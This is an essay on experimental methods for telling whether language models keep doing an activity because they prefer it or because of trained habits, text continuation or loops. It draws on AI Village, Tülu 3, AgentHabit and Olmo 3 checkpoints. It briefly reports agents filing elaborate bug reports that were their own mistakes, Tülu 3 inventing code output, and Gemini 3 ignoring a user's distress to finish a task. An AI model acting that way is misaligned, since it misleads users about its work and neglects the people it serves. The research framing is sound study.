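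The organizers' later instructions suggest that they had noticed the pattern. In October 2025 they again let the agents choose their own goals, but ruled out documents, spreadsheets and reports of supposed bugs because the agents had been producing so many of them (AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!*, 2025). In December they asked the agents not to continue the previous week's goal. The agents still began the week by documenting supposed bugs in elaborate detail, as they had before, and continued until an organizer explained that most of the faults were the agents' own mistakes (AI Digest's *Each agent*, 2025).

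This evidence is thin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the weekly summaries, which carry a warning about possible inaccuracies. The agents also keep notes from one week to the next, so an old task can reappear in the free period because it is still in the notes. No one ran base models or earlier checkpoints in the same setting. The evidence that models with free time ask for instructions is even thinner. According to the October summary, an organizer told agents to stop waiting around, but waiting is different from asking, and no one counted how often agents did either.

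Poor memory can also look like persistence. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks over repeated runs and gave it a file for leaving notes to later runs. Sometimes the model did not record that it had done a task, so it set itself the same task again. It repeated tasks less when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, action and outcome together.

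Left unsupervised, the model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these tasks are common in training data, so the choices were not very distinctive. Their observations are qualitative and come from one small model, but they show why repeating an activity across runs is weak evidence of a preference. To interpret the repetition, the experimenter has to know whether the model remembered the previous run.

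An experimenter can also remove the user from the situation. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* did this with a system prompt stating that each model's final response in a cycle was a private note to itself, and that all activity had to originate from the model. This leaves the model no user's task to return to, but it doesn't remove the habit of finishing tasks, because a model can set itself a project and work through it as if someone had assigned it.

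In a puzzle transcript, the coder should label new puzzles, revisions of earlier puzzles and requests for instructions separately, and count only new puzzles toward persistence. Some new puzzles may still be attempts to continue the job. Starting the session with ten recipes instead of ten puzzles also helps with this problem, because a model with a drive toward puzzles should sometimes switch to them once it is free to choose what to do.

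### Long and elaborate answers

One model might write a bare anagram with a clue, which takes perhaps 30 tokens. Another might add a title, graded hints, a worked solution and a fun fact about the answer, which can bring the total to 300. If the experimenter measures persistence in tokens, the second model seems ten times as persistent as the first, although both wrote one puzzle. Elaboration can also raise a count of puzzles, for instance when a model adds a bonus round to a message that was already complete.

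Preference training can teach this even when raters favor length only slightly. Suppose two answers are equally good, and raters choose the longer one in 60% of comparisons. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's implied preference, in terms of the log-ratios $g$ introduced earlier, matches the raters':

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_{\text{long}}) - g(y_{\text{short}})\,]\big) = 0.6$$

Solving for the difference gives

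$$g(y_{\text{long}}) - g(y_{\text{short}}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx \frac{0.405}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference is about 4.05, so training has multiplied the odds of the long answer over the short one by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. If the model used to write the two equally often, a small preference among raters has led it to write the long one about 98% of the time.

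In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model fitted to these comparisons scores the longer answer 0.405 higher, and the best policy under the drift penalty multiplies the odds by the same factor as before for the same $\beta$. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and raters mark down padding when they notice it. The calculation shows how a weak preference for length can become a strong one, but it doesn't measure how strong that preference is in any current model.

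Recent evidence on that point is mostly indirect. In May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant with "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", so at least one leading developer was still correcting for length. The announcement included no figures. A clean measurement would compare answer lengths on the same prompts before and after preference training, holding everything else fixed.

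During a free period in AI Village in February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dozens of essays about how groups of agents coordinate, and it had finished 52 by the end of one day, according to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026). The organizers had urged the agents to keep performing actions and not to sleep, wait or monitor, so stopping was hardly an option. In the last essay, the model described itself as "synthesizing a series I mostly haven't read". That sounds more like a habit of producing text than an interest in the essays, though a person who wrote so many would seem obsessed with the subject.

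To correct for this, the coder can count finished puzzles and record tokens separately. In each puzzle, the coder can mark the parts a puzzle needs (the scrambled letters, the clue, perhaps the answer) and treat everything else as elaboration. The ten requested puzzles give a baseline, since a model that added fun facts to those will probably also add them in its free time. The length of the model's goodbyes is another easy check, because a goodbye needs hardly any text and a long one suggests a habit of elaborating.

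### Habits from incidental features of SFT data

Raters have a reason to favor long answers, but SFT can also create habits that nobody wanted. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one kind of behavior. A chunk may have its own vocabulary, layout or stock phrases, and the model can learn to treat these as cues for that behavior.

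In their simplest case, Tülu 3, whose developers released all of its training data, tends to end certain math solutions with "I hope it is correct" when the problem has two parts, with labels such as "1." and "2." More than 100,000 training examples contain the pattern, and 93% of the examples with the two-part layout include the phrase. A reader might take the phrase for modesty or a wish for reassurance.

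Murray and colleagues then trained models on different mixtures of this data, some with the phrase and some with it edited out. When the SFT data never contained the phrase, the models never used it, so it could not have come from the base model. Otherwise, how often they used it followed the proportion of examples that contained it. This experiment identifies the examples responsible as well as the stage, which a stage comparison alone can't do.

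To find less obvious cases, the researchers built two tools. The first, SURF, starts from a description of an unwanted behavior, such as using code when nobody asked for it. It combines features of prompts, like "formal vocabulary" or "mentions a car", into new prompts, and a judge scores the target model's replies from 0 to 100. Features that appear in high-scoring cases get more weight in the next round, so the search concentrates on whatever triggers the behavior. The second, TURF, works backward from a bad reply to its likely source. It retrieves the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data, then counts which prompt features often occur with them.

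SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes answers elaborately worded questions with code. TURF traced this to coding datasets with unusually formal prompts. Of the 1,000 retrieved items, 831 used formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 can also pick up a habit from few examples. It learned who made it from only 220 of 940,000 prompts, and it sometimes says its developer made other companies' models too.

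In one of the failures Murray and colleagues found in a commercial model, a user told Claude Opus 4.5 about accidentally locking their son in his room while the boy's friend was crying. The model replied as if this were an amusing riddle, with a donkey as the answer. Murray and colleagues attribute the reply to some feature of the message that resembled riddles from training and triggered the usual response to them. They could not inspect Anthropic's data to confirm this, but it's a much simpler explanation than a drive that makes the model see riddles everywhere.

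Models also kept to a task when the user obviously needed something else. Gemini 3 analyzed code and ignored the distress in the user's comments, which it called distracting. Among the 75 final results of SURF's search for this behavior, 88% were clear failures for Gemini 3 and 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5. SURF looks for failures, so these figures are not rates in ordinary use. They still make it more plausible that models have a habit of returning to the task, since a model that ignores distress to finish an analysis might also ignore permission to stop.

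Tülu 3's developers released checkpoints from after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning, which let Murray and colleagues follow three of the 8B model's habits through the later stages: giving short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, leaving out the introductory sentence before code when the prompt contained "Write a Python function", and using a particular style of math solution when a question had an elaborate framing. For each habit, they added the trigger to ordinary prompts and measured how much more often the behavior occurred.

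The habits generally survived both stages, but their strength changed in no consistent direction, and the researchers found no rule that would have predicted the changes. In another case, Tülu 3 learned to write code for sympy, a math library, when a question contained LaTeX, the notation for typesetting equations. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output and was often wrong. This habit survived reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems.

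An increase in persistence between the SFT checkpoint and the final model is not enough to show that RL created the behavior, because RL may have strengthened a habit that SFT introduced by accident. The study covers only single replies, and its experiments with edited data did not include full RL runs, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Such habits also weaken the comparison with recipes, which exposes only habits that apply to both activities. Suppose one SFT dataset presented word puzzles in sets of twenty. The model could then learn to keep going whenever a conversation looks like that dataset, so it would persist with puzzles but not with recipes. That persistence would still be a trained default, even though it is specific to one activity. An experimenter can search open training data for such a dataset, but for a closed model the best option is the change-of-format test.

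Answer length can also depend on a prompt's surface features. When Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while those of Qwen2-7B hardly changed. A puzzle prompt and a recipe prompt with different layouts could therefore produce answers of different lengths for reasons unrelated to their subjects.

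Earlier conversation tends to weaken these habits. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true statements about inventions when the question took a certain form, but it did so less often when other exchanges came first, even if those exchanges demonstrated the mistake. The experimenter should therefore measure each habit inside a ten-puzzle session, because its strength in a single prompt may be quite different.

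### Measuring the habits with AgentHabit

To measure offers, task return and elaboration in the same transcripts, coders need rules they can all apply in the same way. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a good starting point. Three of the researchers and three language models read 408 records of models doing everyday tasks and proposed 716 ways in which the models differed. The researchers merged these into 23 scales, each with a definition, a set of labels and a rule about what evidence to use.

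Their scale for next-step guidance distinguishes between no offer, one concrete step, several concrete steps, and only an open-ended invitation. "Would you like a harder anagram?" is a concrete step, while "Let me know if you need anything else" is an open-ended invitation. A separate scale records when a model asks the user for input. It excludes generic offers of further help, so polite offers aren't counted as requests for instructions. Other scales measure how far an answer goes beyond the request and how much reasoning it gives.

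The scales are designed for cases where a user has asked for something, so they need some adapting for a free-choice period. The table shows one way to adapt them for the word-puzzle session.

| Habit | What to label | Nearest scale in AgentHabit | Effect on the persistence count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering help | Each offer, its type, and whether the user accepted it | Next-step guidance | Exclude messages with only an offer, and puzzles that follow an accepted offer |
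| Returning to the task | Revisions of earlier puzzles and requests for instructions | Timing of questions to the user | Exclude both, and repeat the test with a different assigned task |
| Elaborating | Tokens beyond the essential parts of a puzzle | Scope adherence, measured on the ten requested puzzles | Count puzzles, and report tokens separately |

Song and colleagues used their scales to profile 18 models on 86 tasks, with three runs of each. For the coding, they chose a language model that matched the majority label of three human annotators in 84% of the cases that had a majority. The profiles were fairly stable, and one built from only nine tasks was enough to identify the same model's profile on the remaining tasks 80% of the time. Claude models tended to finish by offering several concrete next steps, while Qwen models more often offered none, so the same number of offers might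 be normal for one model and unusual for another.

Asking the models about their habits worked much less well. Their most common answer matched their most common behavior on about 51% of the scales, compared with 33% for random guessing. A model's statement that it adds hints only because it loves puzzles is therefore weak evidence even about how often it does so.

The researchers also tested how easily the habits change by prompting Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behavior on each scale. The rarest type of next-step guidance rose from 0.3% of cases to 45%, though the average across all scales rose only from 3.6% to 23%. Endings seem relatively easy to change with a prompt, which fits the explanation of ChatGPT's teasers.

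Fine-tuning had little effect. The researchers trained Gemma 4 12B on records of Claude Opus 5 doing the tasks, once with SFT and once with DPO. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, its similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after SFT and 0.607 after DPO. In the Tülu 3 results, a couple of hundred examples were enough to create a habit, but Murray and colleagues looked for specific responses to specific cues, while Song and colleagues averaged over 23 broad scales and had far less training data. A stage comparison should therefore report offers, task return and length separately, because one of them can change a lot while the average hardly moves.

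## Making base and post-trained models comparable

Comparing training stages requires transcripts from the base model too, but a base model can't easily produce them. The word-puzzle session uses a chat template and ends with a message telling the model it may do anything it likes. A base model has had little or no training on the template's markers, and its training hasn't taught it to connect the "you" in that message with the text it is about to write.

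In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish, so the study gave it plain text beginning "Answer the following question" and kept the chat format for the post-trained version. On prompts about introspection, the word "philosophy" appeared at a rate of 34% in the post-trained model's output and less than 9% in the base model's. The study acknowledges that this gap could be due to the different prompts rather than to training.

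Giving both versions plain text puts the instruction-tuned model at a disadvantage, because it has learned to answer requests rather than finish passages. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models on whether they keep track of what a character wrongly believes, and deliberately gave base and instruction-tuned models the same unformatted passages. For this reason, it then retested 21 of the instruction-tuned models with questions in their own templates. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) also used identical prompts for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, and treats the result as preliminary evidence about one model family.

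Researchers can use the same wording for both models even when the prompt format has to differ. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the components that make it agree with users. The researchers removed the pronouns from the base model's prompts and gave the instruction-tuned model the same pronoun-free wording inside its usual template, so phrasing could not explain a difference between the two. The components that retrieve an answer had almost the same effect in both versions, but post-training had strengthened those that carry a stated opinion.

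### Base models that always pick the first option

An experimenter might try to avoid the chat format by offering a numbered menu, such as (1) write another puzzle, (2) write a recipe, or (3) stop. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used questions of this type from American opinion surveys, with two to five options each. It counted the option number to which the model gave the highest probability as the model's answer.

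Liu and colleagues used three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo 2 7B. Before any SFT, all three chose option 1 on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Because the models had not learned to answer in the required format, the researchers did not treat these answers as value preferences and left the base models out of the analysis. They put every model through SFT first, partly to teach it to reply with an option number.

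A base model like these would seem to strongly prefer whichever activity came first, which is puzzles in the menu above. Rotating the options removes this false preference but does little to reveal a real one. If a model picks the first of three options 95% of the time, it will choose each activity in about a third of the runs, and a preference could affect only the remaining 5% of its choices.

Sometimes a base model can't give the kind of answer a study needs. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first. Its method requires numbered reasoning steps, which the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B reliably produced and the base version rarely did, even with examples to follow. The study concluded that comparing the two would confuse the effects of instruction tuning with the base model's failure to use the format.

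The puzzle session could have a similar problem. Suppose the base model continues with puzzles after the user's free-choice message ends the task, and the SFT checkpoint stops. SFT may have weakened an attraction to puzzles, or it may only have taught the model to follow such a message. To check, the experimenter can replace the free-choice message with "Now write a recipe." If a checkpoint still writes a puzzle, it isn't using the last message, and its free-choice results are very weak evidence about any attraction to puzzles.

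### Ways of prompting a base model

The simplest method is to start a sentence and see how the model would finish it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used this method to test whether one model's preference for an animal could pass to another through unrelated data. They gave small base models openings such as "My favorite animal is the" and recorded the probability of the target animal as the next word. Training might have made that word more likely everywhere, so they also measured its probability after openings like "Two plus two is", where an animal would make no sense. They also trained matching models on data from a teacher model without the preference and reported the difference.

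For puzzles, the opening could be "I had finished my work, so for fun I wrote another", and the experimenter could compare the probabilities of "puzzle" and "recipe". Every checkpoint can complete this sentence, and nobody has to code a transcript. But the model never writes a puzzle and has no chance to stop. The result is closer to a questionnaire answer than to Deci's measure, and for a base model it may only reflect what people tend to write about their free time. One of the two words may also be more common, so a change between checkpoints is more informative than the probability at a single checkpoint.

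Example transcripts come closer to the real session. The experimenter puts a few complete sessions before the test, and the base model picks up the layout from them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which tests how well models apply written criteria, gave base and post-trained models the same six examples. These illustrated three mechanical rules that the study used nowhere else, with one example that satisfied each rule and one that did not.

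A persistence test would need that balance, because examples in which the speaker always carried on after being told to stop would teach persistence. The speaker should therefore stop in half of the examples, and none of them should involve puzzles or recipes. Even then, the examples would influence how often the base model stops, so its overall rate of persistence would mean little, though a difference between its rates on puzzles and recipes would still be informative.

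Examples also close some gaps between base and post-trained models better than others. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, three worked examples raised the base model's accuracy by 20 to 54 percentage points, depending on the question set, but at most 22% of its answers used the numbered steps. A base model in the puzzle session might likewise write decent anagrams without the usual title or clue, and someone coding the transcripts strictly would miss them.

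The experimenter can also give each version a prompt that suits it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this with three pairs of base and post-trained models, two of them from the Olmo 3 family, to test how well they could imitate survey respondents. The base models received an interview transcript that broke off after the label "PARTICIPANT:". The post-trained models received a system prompt telling them to simulate a participant and reflect the full range of American opinion. Each model gave 100 free-text answers to each question, and another language model matched the answers to the survey's options.

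On average, 79% to 87% of the base models' answers were usable, depending on the model. The instructions for matching the answers allowed for messy endings, since a base model may answer the question and then continue the interview by itself. Grief-Albert and colleagues chose free-text answers partly to avoid position bias, which they suspected in a separate test that scored only the first token.

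The base models' answers were closer to the real survey results in every condition, while the post-trained models' answers were much more repetitive. Training is a likely cause, but the prompts also differed. Only the post-trained models were told to cover the full range of opinion, and Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that these models may have been playing an assistant who was playing a survey participant. In a puzzle test, models could similarly persist more or less depending on whether they were prompted with an interview transcript or a system prompt.

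In the first-token test, they chose the prompts that produced the most valid answers, regardless of how well those answers matched the human data. An experimenter could take the same precaution with the puzzle session, using an unrelated activity to choose the layout before counting any puzzles. Otherwise it would be easy to keep adjusting the base model's prompt until the result looked right.

### Removing the chat template

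Post-trained models can also run without their chat template. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models short openings with no particular topic, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, without a system prompt or speaker labels. They used 36 openings in six styles, and each model produced 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

The model families wrote about different things. About 27% of the texts from GPT-OSS models were about programming and 25% about mathematics. Literature was the most common subject for Llama models, at 9%. DeepSeek models wrote about religion more than the others did, though only in 4.6% of texts, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exams. These preferences didn't reliably reflect ability. For example, GPT-OSS models wrote about law in under 0.2% of their texts but aren't necessarily worse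 than the others on legal tests.

With the template on, models often responded to the same openings by asking for instructions. A model given "Let's think step by step." might reply "What would you like to think through step by step?" The template also narrowed what models wrote when they had a task. Asked for a metaphor about time, 14 models mostly chose a river or a weaver, but without the template they also chose a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

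A free-choice test in chat format could therefore miss interests that the format suppresses. But removing the format doesn't show what a model was like before it became an assistant, because the effects of post-training remain in its weights. Together AI's summary of the study, *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), describes the method as a glimpse of the model "before alignment and prompting take over". This is accurate only for prompting, since all 16 models had already been post-trained.

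The habit of offering help can evidently persist without a chat template or a user. In 6.8% of the texts, the model got stuck repeating a phrase. Kwon and Zou counted a text as stuck if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. Over a quarter of the stuck texts from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite phrases such as "let me know" or "feel free to". In one example, GPT-OSS repeatedly writes that it's happy to help and wishes the reader a fantastic day.

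These loops are also a problem for measuring persistence, since more than 96% of them continued to the token limit. A model that repeats one anagram until it reaches the limit would score very high on persistence measured in tokens, so the experimenter should use a filter like Kwon and Zou's before counting.

Even a nearly empty prompt affects what a model writes about. For example, article-style openings led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational ones led to more about mathematics and programming. So the plain format is best used as one of two conditions. *As a Language Model* (2026), which studies how models refer to themselves, compares base and instruction-tuned models with and without the chat template to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format.

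### Ten puzzles predict an eleventh

Once a base model can take part in the session, it will probably write an eleventh puzzle just by continuing the pattern of the text.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured how strongly models adapt to the preceding text. They took human conversations from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews and removed some of one speaker's turns. They had eight base models and their eight instruction-tuned versions fill in the missing turns after reading at least five earlier ones, so they could compare each reply with the original.

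One of their measures compares the length $a$ of the reply with the length $b$ of the previous turn:

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

A reply scores 1 if it is as long as the turn it answers, while a 60-word reply to a 40-word turn scores 0.8. The other measures cover function words, repeated names, and how many words in the reply are new.

Models often adapted to the previous turn more than people did. In 62.5% of the combinations of model and dataset, their replies were significantly closer to the previous turn in length than human replies were, and in 79.2% they reused significantly more of its words. Base models generally adapted more than instruction-tuned ones. The exception was names, which instruction-tuned models repeated more often than people did, while base models were closer to the human rate.

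This evidence about persistence is indirect, because Blevins and colleagues measured the style of replies rather than the choice of an activity. If activities work the same way, the base model may persist more than the post-trained model. The total number of puzzles could then fall during post-training even if a preference for puzzles was growing, because the earlier text would influence the model less. The result for names also suggests that a post-trained model might copy less of the session's style but still stay on its subject.

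The best test for text continuation is to start the session with ten recipes instead of ten puzzles. The recipes need to match the puzzles in length and layout, since a more regular pattern may be easier to continue. The experimenter can also vary the number of earlier puzzles. If persistence rises steadily as that number goes from one to three to ten, the repetition probably causes much of it.

Another option is to replace the earlier puzzles with one line stating that the user asked for ten puzzles and received them. This removes most of the pattern but keeps the information about what the user wanted. A habit of returning to the user's task could survive this change, while text continuation should mostly disappear. The word "puzzles" may still have some effect, so a further version should include no earlier activity.

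### The Olmo 3 family

The experimenter also needs suitable checkpoints. Most public model families offer a base model and a finished assistant, which is enough to show that something changed in between. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compared ten such pairs on internal measures of how models represent and control behavior, and found that the direction of the changes varied from pair to pair. Because public pairs can't show which part of the training caused a change, the study also trained models from a fixed base, varying SFT and reward optimization separately.

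A checkpoint from every stage doesn't completely solve this, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Liu and colleagues point out that a stage's effect may therefore depend on what came before, so they trained their models along five routes: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. Models exaggerated the majority opinion in their training data less when reinforcement learning came last than when DPO did.

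Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best public model family for this purpose because it has several branches and its developers released the checkpoints, data and code. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 13 of its 7B checkpoints to find where in post-training the models' answers become less varied. The table combines their description of the branches with the developers' own.

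| Branch | Starts from | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Scratch | About 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material, then long documents |
| Think | Base | SFT on about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning from two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RL on about 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct | Think after its SFT stage | SFT on about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, including function calls, then DPO on about 260,000 pairs, then RL |
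| RL-Zero | Base | RL only, in separate versions for math, code, following precise instructions, and a general mix |

Base, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero come from a branching training process, so they can't be treated as successive steps. RL-Zero branches directly from Base. The Instruct branch starts from the Think model after its SFT stage, so Instruct-SFT has been through two rounds of SFT, with about 4.5 million examples in total. If it offers more help than Base, either round could be responsible, and only a comparison with Think-SFT can separate them. The finished Think and Instruct models share that first round of SFT but were trained separately afterward, so a difference between them isn't the effect of any one stage.

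According to *Olmo 3*, the preference data for Instruct includes multi-turn conversations and was designed to encourage concise answers. Elaboration may therefore fall during preference training in this branch, even though raters' slight preference for length would usually increase it. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the RL stage has no penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, so there is less reason to expect habits from SFT to survive it unchanged.

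Think models also differ in format because they write out their reasoning before answering. Karouzos and colleagues retested these models with the reasoning suppressed by starting each answer with an empty reasoning block. The loss of variety they were studying remained, so they attributed it to the weights. An experimenter could use the same control when testing persistence, since reasoning about what the user wants might lead a model to start another puzzle.

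The main weakness of Olmo 3 for this comparison is that its base model was already trained on text in which requests receive helpful answers. Its mid-training stage, which uses 100 billion tokens of selected material, includes instruction data and examples of written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. If Olmo 3 Base offers another puzzle or returns to the user's task, it may have learned to do so in mid-training. An experimenter who then finds that SFT adds little might wrongly conclude that the habit comes from ordinary human writing.

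The developers released intermediate checkpoints, so the experimenter can also test the model as it was before mid-training. A habit that Base has and this checkpoint lacks probably comes from the material selected for mid-training. That material includes a lot of math and code as well as instruction data, so the instruction data is only one possible cause. The earlier model may also be worse at writing puzzles. It was trained on some assistant text too, since recent web pages contain chatbot conversations, but it's still a better control than Base. With most other model families, nobody outside the company can tell how much instruction data the base model was trained on.

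### A crossed design for the puzzle session

*Articulation Upper Bounds* combines these controls in a useful design. It ran the base models with the worked examples, the post-trained models with the same examples, and the post-trained models again in their chat format. The first two conditions differ only in training, and the last two only in format. For the puzzle session, the design also needs to vary the earlier activity.

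An experiment could use six Olmo 3 checkpoints: Base, Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO, the finished Instruct model, and the general version of RL-Zero. Base and RL-Zero, which have had no SFT, would get the session only as a plain transcript with speaker labels. The other four would get it both as a plain transcript and in the chat template, making ten combinations of checkpoint and format. Each combination would run with four histories: ten puzzles, ten recipes, a one-line note about ten puzzles, and no earlier activity. With 100 runs in each of the 40 conditions, this would take 4,000 sessions, which is feasible for 7B models.

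The free-choice message has to make sense after all four histories. "There is nothing to do now. Anything is fine, including stopping" does, unlike "The task is over", and it also avoids the word "you". In the plain transcript, the experimenter should cut the output at the next speaker label, because a base model may otherwise write the user's next message, such as a request for a puzzle. Stopping could mean a short goodbye or an immediate end to the text.

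Researchers also have to choose a sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every checkpoint, although the recommended setting for Base is 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison cleaner, but a low temperature can encourage repetition, especially in base models. It would be safer to run part of the test at both settings.

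The table lists the comparisons that change one thing at a time.

| Compare | Keep the same | What a difference in new puzzles isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Ten puzzles with ten recipes | Checkpoint and format | The total effect of the earlier activity |
| Ten puzzles with a note about them | Checkpoint and format | Continuation of the visible text |
| A note about ten puzzles with no earlier activity | Checkpoint and format | Return to what the user wanted, plus any effect of mentioning puzzles |
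| Chat template with plain transcript | Post-trained checkpoint and history | Behavior that the assistant format brings out |
| Base with Think-SFT | Plain transcript and history | The first round of SFT, including any new ability to use the free-choice message |
| Think-SFT with Instruct-SFT | Format and history | The second round of SFT |
| Instruct-SFT with Instruct-DPO | Format and history | Preference training |
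| Instruct-DPO with the finished Instruct | Format and history | RL after the other stages |
| Base with RL-Zero | Plain transcript and history | RL without any example answers |

The table omits the easiest comparison to run, testing Base on a plain transcript against the finished Instruct model in its chat template. This comparison changes the training and the format together, so it can't separate their effects.

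The comparisons also need to be combined. If ten earlier puzzles increase puzzle-writing by the same amount in Base and in the finished model, and ten recipes do the same for recipes, text continuation is enough to explain the persistence. If the finished model often switched to puzzles after ten recipes, in both formats, and Base never did, post-training would have added something specific to puzzles. That could still be a habit from an SFT dataset full of puzzles, but with Olmo 3 the experimenter can search the training data for such a dataset, remove it and retrain the model.

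## How open-ended behavior changes from stage to stage

In the published experiment closest to the puzzle session, two copies of a model talk to each other with no task. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (February 2026) describes what the copies write over 30 turns, and reports the same experiment on Olmo checkpoints from different stages of training. An attractor state is a kind of text that a conversation settles into and stays in.

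The Olmo transcripts move from stock phrases through fantasy fiction and physics to something like meditation. Most of this shift probably has more mundane causes than the model developing tastes, although reading the transcripts in order can give that impression.

### Olmo checkpoints talking to themselves

Each copy had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The experimenter used five opening prompts, including "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." and "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" Finished models from the large developers each tended to settle into a recognizable kind of text. One theory was that a long, strange conversation pushes a model back toward its base-model behavior. The experimenter used the Olmo checkpoints to look into this.

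The transcripts come from two branches of 32B models, Think and Instruct. The experimenter removed the Think models' written-out reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Branch | What the copies wrote |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, step 1000 | Think | Repeated tokens and safety phrases, with growing chains of postscripts offering help |
| SFT, step 6000 | Think | Exact two-turn loops in all five conversations |
| SFT | Instruct | Exact two-turn loops of empty assistant phrases, starting between turns 2 and 11 |
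| DPO | Instruct | Programming tutorials, a fantasy story with an advancing plot, plans for a festival |
| RL, steps 50 and 500 | Think | The richest content, including physics, gene editing and the vampire squid |
| RL, step 2300 | Think | Sparse "zen" messages in four of five conversations |
| Released model | Think | "Zen" messages in two of five conversations, other material in the rest |

At SFT step 6000, one copy says it is glad to help with learning, creative ideas or a challenge, and asks what is on the other's mind. The other copy replies with exactly the same message. Both have the assistant's habit of offering help and waiting for a user's request, but neither has a task to give. Once the message has appeared a few times, repeating it also becomes the most likely continuation of the text.

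The theory about base models may therefore be half right, since the repetition could come from text prediction but the repeated phrases come from assistant training. No results are reported for a base checkpoint, so the experiment can't show whether a base model would loop in the same way. An informal test that fed a Llama 3 8B base model its own output offers a little support. With an empty or one-word prompt, the model produced no structured text, and after the line "You are a helpful assistant" it mostly repeated that line. The test deserves very little weight because it had about 20 runs per condition, used simple pattern matching for scoring, and had problems with its control runs.

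The "zen" messages are harder to interpret. A typical one contains a leaf emoji and a statement that the copy is listening and waiting. The released Think model writes "I'm here. Always.", which is close in meaning to the SFT checkpoint's longer statement that it is here to support you. These messages may also be as close to stopping as the setup allows, since a chat model has to write something every turn. A coder could reasonably record them as stopping, though in a simple count of turns they would look like a strong attraction to meditation.

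With only five conversations per checkpoint, small differences mean little. If RL step 2300 and the released model were equally likely to turn "zen", a split of four against two or wider would still occur in that direction about a quarter of the time. The wording of the prompts may also matter, since "This is an open-ended space. Go wherever feels right." sounds rather like the start of a guided meditation. The table also mixes branches, so the difference between its DPO row and its RL rows isn't the effect of RL alone. The contrast between late SFT, where every conversation looped, and the later checkpoints is more convincing.

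A reader of the post tried to measure the repetition by compressing the transcript files with brotli, a general-purpose compression program. Repetitive text compresses more, so a high ratio of original to compressed size suggests loops. For the 32B Think model, the ratios were 17 to 54 for files from the SFT stage, 16 for the DPO file, 15 to 17 for files from three RL checkpoints, and 17 for the released model's file. Files from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had ratios of 11 or 12.

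Like the transcripts, the ratios show SFT as the most repetitive stage, but they are a crude measure. Four files from SFT step 1000 ranged from 17 to 54, so a single file is weak evidence about its checkpoint. File length and formatting also affect the ratio, and one Llama file had a ratio of only 1.2, probably because it contained hardly any text. The files also don't exactly match the checkpoints in the post. For example, the RL files are from steps 100, 400 and 750, and the list has OLMo 2 files where the post describes an OLMo 3.1 Instruct model.

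Compression also misses loops whose wording changes, because it treats much of the reworded text as new. Two copies of the finished Instruct model, for example, got stuck saying goodbye, each wishing the other calm harbors, gentle tides and guiding stars in a slightly different order every time.

### Separating loops from choices

Kwon and Zou's filter catches loops inside a single text, but it would miss a model that writes the same anagram on every turn, because each message looks normal on its own. Such a model would score as highly persistent on almost any simple measure.

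Loops have known causes that have nothing to do with liking an activity. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning, and counted a response as a loop if the same run of 30 text units appeared at least 20 times. All the open reasoning models it tested looped at low temperature, and less as the temperature rose. Weaker models looped more, and one 1.5B model looped in 76% of its responses at low temperature. Models trained to imitate a larger model's answers could loop far more than the larger model, which suggests that they had not fully learned to imitate it. Olmo's Think models also learned from larger models' answers during SFT, so some of their looping may have the same cause, although the study measured loops within single answers rather than conversations.

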